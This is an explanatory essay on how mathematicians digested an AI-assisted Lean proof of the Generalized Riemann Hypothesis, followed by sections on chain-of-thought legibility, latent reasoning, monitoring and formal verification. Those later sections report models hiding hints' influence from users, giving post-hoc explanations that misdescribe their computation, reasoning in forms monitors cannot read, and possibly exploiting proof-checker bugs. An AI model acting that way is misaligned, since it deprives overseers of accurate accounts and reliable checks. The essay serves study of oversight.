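On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). All three came with Lean proofs, and people had relied heavily on AI to produce them. A result about fluids without friction ranked first because it had a proof that people could read. A similar result about fluids with friction ranked second because its paper was readable only in a technical sense, though the general strategy was clear. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last because it existed only in Lean.

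Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to ask would help. That is an advantage over OpenAI's October papers, although Alpöge could answer fewer questions about the proof than most authors can about theirs.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, was an early aid to readers. It divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the Lean files. It locates the difficulty in a single estimate, an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are well understood, but the atlas does not explain why the estimate is true.

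Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on November 21 and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide covers only the zeta function and tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It works out the simplest case in full and derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate. But it reduces the estimate itself to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it fully proves, so a reader would learn what remained to be shown but not why it was true.

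On November 24, three other mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration. Fukui reports that one of its goals is a human-readable proof.

The next day Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a far shorter Lean proof of these theorems. According to Rubinstein, its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and its readable edition about 300,000. Reading the compact edition at ten seconds a line would take about 211 hours, or a little over five weeks full-time, down from almost 24 years five days earlier.

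The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so readers cannot judge how hard a proof is to follow from its length alone, contrary to what Letovsky's measure would suggest. The extra lines presumably help because they show what the steps are for. According to Fukui, Sernau's page stated that no mathematician had read the proof through.

By the end of the month people could also read the argument outside Lean. Baiying Liu's paper is about 700 pages long and follows Sernau's version, but it relies only on published mathematics, so readers don't need the Lean files for any step. Liu thanks a colleague for pointing out an error, so people had begun to read it critically. A new paper of this length could easily contain other errors, but they would not cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has already checked it.

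On December 1, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theater.

The following day Olga Holtz posted a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which derives the hypothesis from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes. Bug.hr's *Claude riješio, ChatGPT sažeo* gives its length as six pages. Holtz explicitly leaves out the proof of the remaining arithmetic estimate, which takes hundreds of pages in Liu's paper. Holtz's title is therefore only partly accurate, because the six pages cover the part mathematicians found easiest from the start.

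### Who can explain what?

By early December, mathematicians could explain the theorem's statement, why an upper limit on one weighted sum over primes implies it, and roughly how a chain of theta lifts produces that limit. Specialists could also read a full proof of the limit. But nobody seems to have found a short explanation for why the two estimates of the volume are so close, or to know how much of the machinery is necessary for the proof. Alpöge expects massive simplifications to the proof.

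AI systems did much of the explaining. The table compares five attempts to make the proof easier to follow. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Gemini is Google's AI model.

| Account | What AI did | What happens to the hard estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide | Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write it | It rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's shorter Lean proof | Claude worked on it with Sernau and colleagues | Lean accepts a full proof |
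| Bartosz Naskręcki's commentary on Sernau's proof | AI agents wrote it | The agents go through it unit by unit |
| Liu's paper | Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and auditing | Liu proves it in about 600 pages |
| Holtz's paper | ChatGPT condensed the argument | Holtz does not derive it |

AI also wrote for people with no training in the subject. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, credits Claude Fable 5.2 with a website, published eight days after the announcement, that introduces the zeta function through interactive diagrams.

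An explanation is no worse for being written by an AI. Someone who works through Liu's paper and can then defend it at a blackboard understands the argument, whoever wrote it. But an explanation adds nothing to human comprehension until someone reads it, and no human had reviewed the commentary by Naskręcki's agents when Fukui was writing. Readers also depend on the AI to be right. They can use Lean to confirm that a lemma is true, but not to confirm a remark that the lemma is central to the argument or that an easier route would fail.

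People can also show that they understand a proof by using its ideas elsewhere. On November 29, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Liu and AxiomMath, a company that builds AI for mathematics, independently released papers that extend the result to many larger number systems. Liu says both papers use the same strategy of theta lifts and determinants but carry it out in substantially different ways.

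This is the strongest sign so far that the method can be used beyond the original problem. It is weaker evidence that people understand the method well, because AI systems could have done much of the adapting. Mathematicians usually infer that whoever extends an idea has understood it, but they can no longer safely do so when that person has an AI that can extend the idea for them.

### What is lost when the proof comes first

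*Bernhard Riemann* (2026) quotes a 1991 interview in which Weil said that when he was young he hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and later he hoped to read and understand a proof. In old age he would have been content "just to learn that a proof exists". With Alpöge's release, everyone immediately learned that a proof existed, but reading and understanding it was still a distant prospect.

How much this matters depends on what mathematicians want proofs for. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that a proof is valuable mainly for the understanding it brings. Henry Cohn adds a practical argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He thinks outsiders cannot just ask mathematicians for answers and do without the explanations, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out which questions to ask.

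The Riemann hypothesis is an exception in one respect, because mathematicians chose the question long ago and worked out many of its consequences in advance, so people can use the theorem straight away. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is guaranteed to give the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. That guarantee is now unconditional, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is. Cohn's warning applies more to later uses of the method, since someone has to decide which problems it might solve and whether they are worth solving.

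Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". He argues that nobody can apply the idea to another problem until someone understands why the chain of lifts works. The papers of November 29 suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for closely related problems. A problem in a different part of mathematics would be a better test, because the difficulty there is seeing that the method applies at all.

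*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) focuses more on incentives. Mathematicians have long treated proofs of open problems as a proxy for their real goal of furthering human understanding. The proxy works less well when AI can produce proofs without anyone understanding them. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". Mathematicians call an argument motivated when a reader can see why someone would try each step.

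The length of Claude's chain shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Alpöge was astonished when Claude suggested √*x*, and then felt it could hardly have been anything else. A reader who knows only that the chain has √*x* lifts can check the steps that follow, but the inequality *R* ≤ 2*E*/*m* shows why that number is right. Sanderson's proposal would reward people who write accounts that include this kind of explanation, which seems sensible, although journals would also have to decide what to do when an AI writes one.

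In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. They wrote in September, after OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. The comparison is imperfect even if AI becomes better than people at every kind of proof, because a chess player only has to decide what to play, while mathematicians also decide what to define and what to ask. But professional chess and Go players show that people can keep learning a subject after machines have surpassed them.

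Nobody had to read Alpöge's 17 million lines to know that they proved the right theorem, but somebody had to understand the formal statement. Fukui reports that eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four criteria for trusting a proof in Lean, and that the first is whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

Knowing that a proof is correct also makes it easier to study. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of another famous conjecture, and experts spent years unsure whether the proof was wrong or they had failed to understand it. Two of them reported a gap in 2018. A journal published the proof in 2021, but most mathematicians still do not accept it. Readers who get stuck on the Riemann proof can be confident that there is a correct argument to understand.

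### A delay or a limit?

The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the Riemann proof to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he adds that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new kind of mathematics. If Claude had only tried combinations of known results until one worked, there might be nothing more to explain, as with the long wins in chess endgame databases.

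The structure of the proof suggests otherwise. Unlike a database win, it has a plan that people can state in a few sentences, a clear ancestor in Stepanov's method, and a central inequality that shows why the chain is as long as it is. Zador's other point also favors human comprehension, because if all the ingredients are known, somebody already teaches each of them. Liu's reliance on published results is stronger evidence that people can understand the proof.

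Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof might be mathematics' version of AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo never explained that move to Go players, whereas mathematicians have every step of the proof and can ask an AI to shorten or rewrite any part of it. They have much more to read, but also a much better chance of finding out why the proof works.

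The evidence so far therefore suggests that human understanding of the proof was only delayed. The proof was incomprehensible in practice on November 20 because it was too long and nobody had written it for human readers. Within two weeks it was far shorter, and people had put much of it into ordinary mathematical language. A limit in principle on human understanding would become apparent only if specialists still could not explain the argument after years of study. Two weeks is too short to rule out such a limit, but nothing in the record suggests one.

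The delay could still be long for any one person. The proof that classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. It was announced as complete in 1983, but one missing case wasn't finished until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages, which is longer than Liu's entire paper. According to Fukui, no referee ever read the whole proof, and mathematicians are still writing a simpler one. They produced the proof without AI, and understand it only by dividing it among themselves. Understanding of the Riemann proof may be divided in the same way, with one group of specialists able to explain the theta lifts, another the lower estimate, and very few people both.

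## Can people follow how AI systems reason?

Mathematicians can trust Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it, because Lean checks the finished argument. Few AI outputs come with such a check. When a language model recommends a treatment or changes a company's software, people often want to know why, and the obvious place to look is its chain of thought.

### Why there is anything to read

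A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in a row before writing. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes a single pass as broad but shallow thinking.

A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which the next pass takes in at the bottom of the stack and continues from. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information can only travel up through the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore pass through the written text. The paper had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations.

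People can read a model's reasoning because developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of human text and only later train it to solve problems. The model learns to write in English or another human language, and it usually continues to do so after the later training. In principle, though, the tokens could have meanings that people don't know.

The reasoning that models write out may not stay readable. In the later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for a correct final answer regardless of what it wrote on the way. Nothing then discourages the model from drifting away from ordinary English, and Korbak and colleagues cite early experiments in which this happened. They expect the risk to grow as developers do more of this training. Rewarding short chains of thought, which are cheaper, may also lead the model to leave out steps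 that a reader needs.

Developers could instead reward reasoning that looks clear and sensible. This could make a chain of thought more legible but less faithful, because the model would be learning to produce text that pleases a reader, and that text may not match how it reaches its answers. Korbak and colleagues do not reject the idea, since this kind of training might also make models reason more safely.

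### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model could also stop writing its reasoning down. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

An ordinary language model converts each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then transform. The final list, called the last hidden state, represents the results of the model's computation so far. The model uses it to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It then uses that token's own list of numbers as the input to the next pass.

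A language model discards a lot of information when it picks a token. GPT-2, the small 2019 model that Hao and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token can convey at most about 16 bits. The last hidden state, which the model uses to pick the token, contains 768 numbers even in the smallest version of GPT-2.

Coconut skips the choice. Let *e*(*x*ₜ) be the list of numbers for the token at position *t*, and let *h*ₜ₋₁ be the last hidden state from the position before. Then the input at position *t* is

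*e*(*x*ₜ) when the model reasons in words, and *h*ₜ₋₁ when it reasons in numbers.

Each hidden state that is fed straight back into the model is called a "continuous thought". A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker switches it back, and it writes its answer in words.

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. For a problem with a three-step written solution, the model first trains on the question, all three steps and the answer. The researchers then replace the first step with one or two continuous thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. Next they replace the first two steps, and finally all three. The thoughts only have to help the model predict the remaining text and don't have to encode the deleted sentences, so the model might represent the problem in a way that no person would.

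The written steps were still essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped the early stages, the model solved only 14.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than a model trained without any reasoning. The table compares the full method with the alternatives.

| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning in words | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Simple logic problems | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
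| Logic problems that need more search | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

In the third test, the model reads statements that link made-up categories, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus", and must say which category someone belongs to. To see what Coconut was doing, Hao and colleagues interrupted it after each thought and made it continue in words. In one problem, after one thought, the model spread its probability over four categories, with the most (33%) on "lempus". After two thoughts, it put 87% on "rorpus", which follows from one of the other three. A model reasoning in words would have had to choose one of the four at the first step. Hao and colleagues conclude that a continuous thought can keep several possibilities open at once.

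The researchers could partly read reasoning that contained no words, which is quite good news for comprehension. But the search may matter less than it appears to. A version of the model trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on the same test, so most of the improvement probably came from the training schedule. That version scored only 21.6% on school mathematics, so continuous thoughts did help there, though they still worked less well than reasoning in words.

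Published research on such designs has mostly remained small in scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a related method on models with up to about four billion weights. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only about ten such steps. Researchers can examine ten steps one by one, but they have little to compare them with. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out that nobody can write down what a correct continuous thought should look like, as people can for reasoning in words.

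In September 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, contrasts Astra with existing leading models, which keep track of their ideas by writing them down in English.

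Every language model does some calculation between one token and the next without writing it out, so the difference is in how much it can do there. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent leading models have become better at solving problems without any chain of thought, and that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. Even if OpenAI had never changed its architecture, the share of the reasoning that people can read would have shrunk.

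### Strange words in the chain of thought

Bronson Schoen reads chains of thought for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, summarizes Schoen's findings. As training goes on, some models use a few words far more often than people do, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. For example, a model may write "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then continue the calculation.

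Readers can work out some of this vocabulary. "Craft" often seems to mark the point where a model turns from working on the problem to composing its reply, and a capitalized "Myself" seems to refer to the particular copy of the model that is running. These are unusual names for ordinary ideas, so a glossary would make them readable, but it would not help with a word that has no consistent meaning.

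According to Schoen, models develop a kind of shorthand, like someone's private notes on a phone, because nothing in training holds the chain of thought to standard English. Other researchers suspect that much of the strange text is just drift and doesn't help the model reason. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and an efficient shorthand would be unlikely to repeat a word.

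Researchers can test whether such a passage helps the model by deleting it and seeing whether the answers get worse. But even if the answers get worse, the passage might not mean anything. Hao and colleagues replaced Coconut's continuous thoughts with identical "pause" tokens that carried no message. The model scored 24.1% on school mathematics, compared with 21.6% when it had neither. Extra tokens give a model more passes through its layers, so they can help a little regardless of their content. A better test would be to replace the strange words with other strange words. If the answers stayed just as good, there would be no point in trying to decode the passage.

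Legibility also depends on who is reading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade chains of thought on legibility and on coverage, or whether the text includes all the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer themselves. This is inexpensive, but an AI grader might follow text that people cannot. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito argue for assessing strong models partly by how their reasoning affects weaker ones. Developers often use a weaker model as a monitor, so a chain of thought that only another strong model can read would be of limited use to them.

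Asking the model what it meant doesn't help much either. According to Techno 之王, a model that has filled its chain of thought with the word "illusions" will deny having used it when asked why.

### Does the text describe the real reasons?

A chain of thought in perfect English can still be unfaithful, so researchers set up tests where they already know one of the real reasons for an answer. A common method is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

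*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint gave the user's opinion, and another contained information the model was not supposed to have. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 39.7% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. Young took the six kinds of hint from an earlier Anthropic study, and he reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

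These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. The large differences between models are probably real, but a five-point difference between two studies means very little.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically hide it from the user. That may be too strong, since final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. But the gap still matters for users who see only the answer.

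Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, seem to do better on this kind of test than other language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such cues significantly more often. The paper suggests that using fixed rules to reward correct answers may encourage them to do so. If so, the kind of training that could make chains of thought less legible may have made them more faithful.

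Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, but someone who read only one might not notice a problem. The pattern suggests that the models favored an answer first and produced the argument afterwards.

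### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on the text it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Individual neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing. They traced which features influenced one another as Claude answered a question. Then they tested their explanation by changing those features in the original model.

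One of the questions was 36 + 59. Claude answered 95 without writing any working. Inside, two calculations ran side by side.

The first path was approximate. A feature for adding a number near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92.

The second dealt only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a feature that worked like an entry in a memorized addition table, giving a sum that ends in 5.

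Neither calculation gives the answer alone. Together they do, because the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same features as before, so the explanation did not accurately describe what Claude had done.

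Claude's explanations of how it does arithmetic don't match its internal calculations, and researchers think this is because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written. It learned to do arithmetic because training strengthened whatever internal calculation gave the right answer, and nothing connected that calculation to the explanations.

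The schoolbook explanation is easy to follow and proves that 36 + 59 is 95. But an explanation can either justify an answer or describe how someone reached it, an ambiguity that also affected Yampolskiy's arguments. A justification is enough for a child learning addition, but someone who wants to predict Claude's mistakes needs to know how it reached the answer, and would be misled by what Claude said. If Claude used the school method, it might fail to carry a 1, but it should get a sum with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 57, right. With the method it actually used, a bad rough estimate could make either answer wrong by ten.

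The internal account passes this kind of test fairly well. The same table entry for 6 + 9 also becomes active when Claude fills in the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude changed the year to 1998, as their explanation predicted. By the standard of predicting how changes affect the result, they had understood this small part of the model.

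Claude had not written a chain of thought for the addition, so its explanation came after the fact. Reasoning written before an answer may or may not match what the model computed, and it can look equally convincing either way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features represented the intermediate step it described, finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When it was given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led there.

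Examining a model's internal computation is still slow and unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even in those cases captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic says it takes a few hours to understand what happens on a prompt of tens of words. If every 50 words took three hours, a 10,000-word chain of thought would take 600 hours.

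### Do people need new words for machine concepts?

The addition features are unfamiliar, but ordinary words describe them well. No one teaches "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" as a concept, yet readers understand it at once. Many interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI models, hope that most machine concepts will be like this, so that people can map them onto concepts they already have.

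Anthropic's research offers some evidence that people can follow how AI systems reason. When Claude is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses the same core features for smallness and for opposites, then translates the result into the language of the question. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced those with features for California, it answered Sacramento. Claude appears to divide up these concepts much as people do, though a model could have represented them in a way that no person would recognize.

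Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, disagree. They start from the premise that machines and people have different concepts, even where the concepts look the same. For instance, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this name encourages people to assume that the neuron represents sentiment as humans understand it, and that a new name would remind people to look for the differences.

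They also think new words would have the right level of detail. A list of every number in a network is too detailed to use, and a remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague. Words that stay in use tend to fall in between, and people can combine them with other words. They compare this to chess, where players would take far longer to describe forks and pins without those terms.

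In a first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model without changing its existing weights. They used examples of preferred responses to find a list of numbers to represent each new word. They could then use the word in a prompt like any other. One word let them control the length of the model's responses. Another stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so they could see what kinds of response that word produced.

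One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe a new concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". If a long description always exists, new words are a convenience, although Letovsky's account of comprehension suggests that they are a very important one, because each new definition shortens everything that uses it.

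Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, but another objection is that it will close by itself as models improve, since they have already become much better at human tasks. The evidence from Claude does not settle this. Larger models share more of their features across languages, which suggests that their concepts are becoming more general, but general concepts need not be human ones. AlphaZero's chess concepts are better evidence that some gap remains, because grandmasters could sometimes apply them even though nobody could say exactly what they were.

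A new word does not provide understanding either. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a useful word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand. Someone could name any pattern in a network without understanding it. People can test a label, old or new, by using it to predict when the pattern will appear and what will happen if someone changes it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with *Polymer*. They can keep an old word such as "sentiment" where it predicts correctly, but if it fails in a consistent way, they have found something that needs a new word.

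### How long will monitoring work?

Developers can benefit from a chain of thought without understanding all of it. They can have another AI system monitor the text and flag anything suspicious for a person to review. Such a monitor can catch a model that openly writes about cheating on a task, even if the rest of its reasoning is incomplete or full of odd words.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor AI systems through their chains of thought new and fragile. A chain of thought may be informative because the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, or because it merely tends to. The first reason is more dependable and applies to the hardest tasks, which may include many of the most dangerous ones. But as models learn to do more without writing, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. They also warn that a chain of thought with no signs of misbehavior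 is not by itself strong evidence that a model is safe.

They advise developers to measure how well monitoring works for each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if training makes a model harder to monitor, a developer could go back to an earlier version. They do not recommend always protecting the chain of thought, because a change that makes it slightly less informative might make the model much safer.

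In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, published a report about how oversight could get worse, based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI's introduction to the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, treats monitoring as one part of oversight, alongside testing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than expected.

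This is stronger evidence than the warnings of 2025, which were arguments about what might happen, because it comes from tests of new models. But it concerns whether monitors can catch bad behavior, and people can lose that ability and still understand a model's work. For example, a mathematician could follow a clear proof from a model whose chain of thought was unreadable.

The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* separates three problems. The chain of thought may leave out relevant information, it may present the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. The first is the most serious, because no reader can recover what the text does not contain. The paper reports that training models to be easier to monitor worked in several settings, including on models that had become harder to monitor, and it links the improvement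 to more faithful reasoning. It is still unknown whether the gains would last through further training, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

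## How can a result be checked without being understood?

People can sometimes check an AI's answer even if they cannot follow how the AI reached it. The check may take seconds even if finding the answer took months. Checking works best when someone can say exactly, in advance, what would make an answer correct.

### Multiplying is easier than factoring

Someone could find two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first prime that divides it evenly is 83, the 23rd prime. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

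The gap between the work of checking factors and the work of finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by hand takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious but possible. Finding those primes from their product by trying each prime in turn would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but in 2005 factoring a 200-digit number still took one team the equivalent of decades on a single processor. Multiplying the factors proves they are correct without showing how anyone found them.

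A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. This would help people supervise a superhuman AI, because the AI could search for solutions and people could check them.

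But the theory covers only problems with a precise test for a solution, and a plan to end a recession has no such test. Economists disagree about what would count as success, and nobody can be sure whether the plan works without carrying it out.

Some precise claims are also hard to check. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometers by adding up the distances, but no one knows a quick way to confirm in general that no shorter route exists. Likewise, an AI's claim that its plan will work is easier to check than a claim that its plan is the best one.

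### Four questions about 17 million lines

Formal proofs fit the theory much better. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition David Hilbert proposed about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list line by line without understanding the statements.

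"The proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives Kevin Buzzard's four criteria for trusting such a claim. One day after Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, applied the criteria to the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct.

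| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts in Lean and number theory read Mathlib's definition | It states the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people had Lean process the whole archive | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement | Exact match |
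| Does it exploit a fault in the checker? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, went through the exported proof | They accepted it |

A very large proof can be difficult to compile. According to Xena, when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

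Andrew Sutherland of MIT (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled on the day of the announcement. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code had added no other assumptions. A checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads, equivalent to about three and a half hours on a single thread. Alpöge and Claude had spent about six weeks finding the proof.

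Some of the checks ran into problems. One program hit its default time limit on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that, as of November 22, Lean's own checker had accepted every file but had not finished checking the exported proof, and Buzzard was still waiting for the official comparison tool. Rubinstein ran that tool on Luke Sernau's shorter proof of the same theorems. After five hours, it had confirmed the statements, and all six checkers had accepted the proof.

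Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This is less worrying because both published their methods and logs, and other people repeated the checks on their own machines and got the same results.

The fourth question is about the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether each step is valid. A bug in it might let a false proof through. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few such bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people then worried that an AI asked for a proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent try it without being explicitly told to.

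Running several checkers helps, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not rule out a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The team therefore made a second version in the language Rust, which is unlikely to share such a bug.

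So a very small doubt remains. Maier quotes Sutherland, who told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

### Someone has to read the statement

No checker can answer Buzzard's first question. A program can compare two formal statements, but only a person can judge whether either one matches what mathematicians mean.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a grammatical statement.

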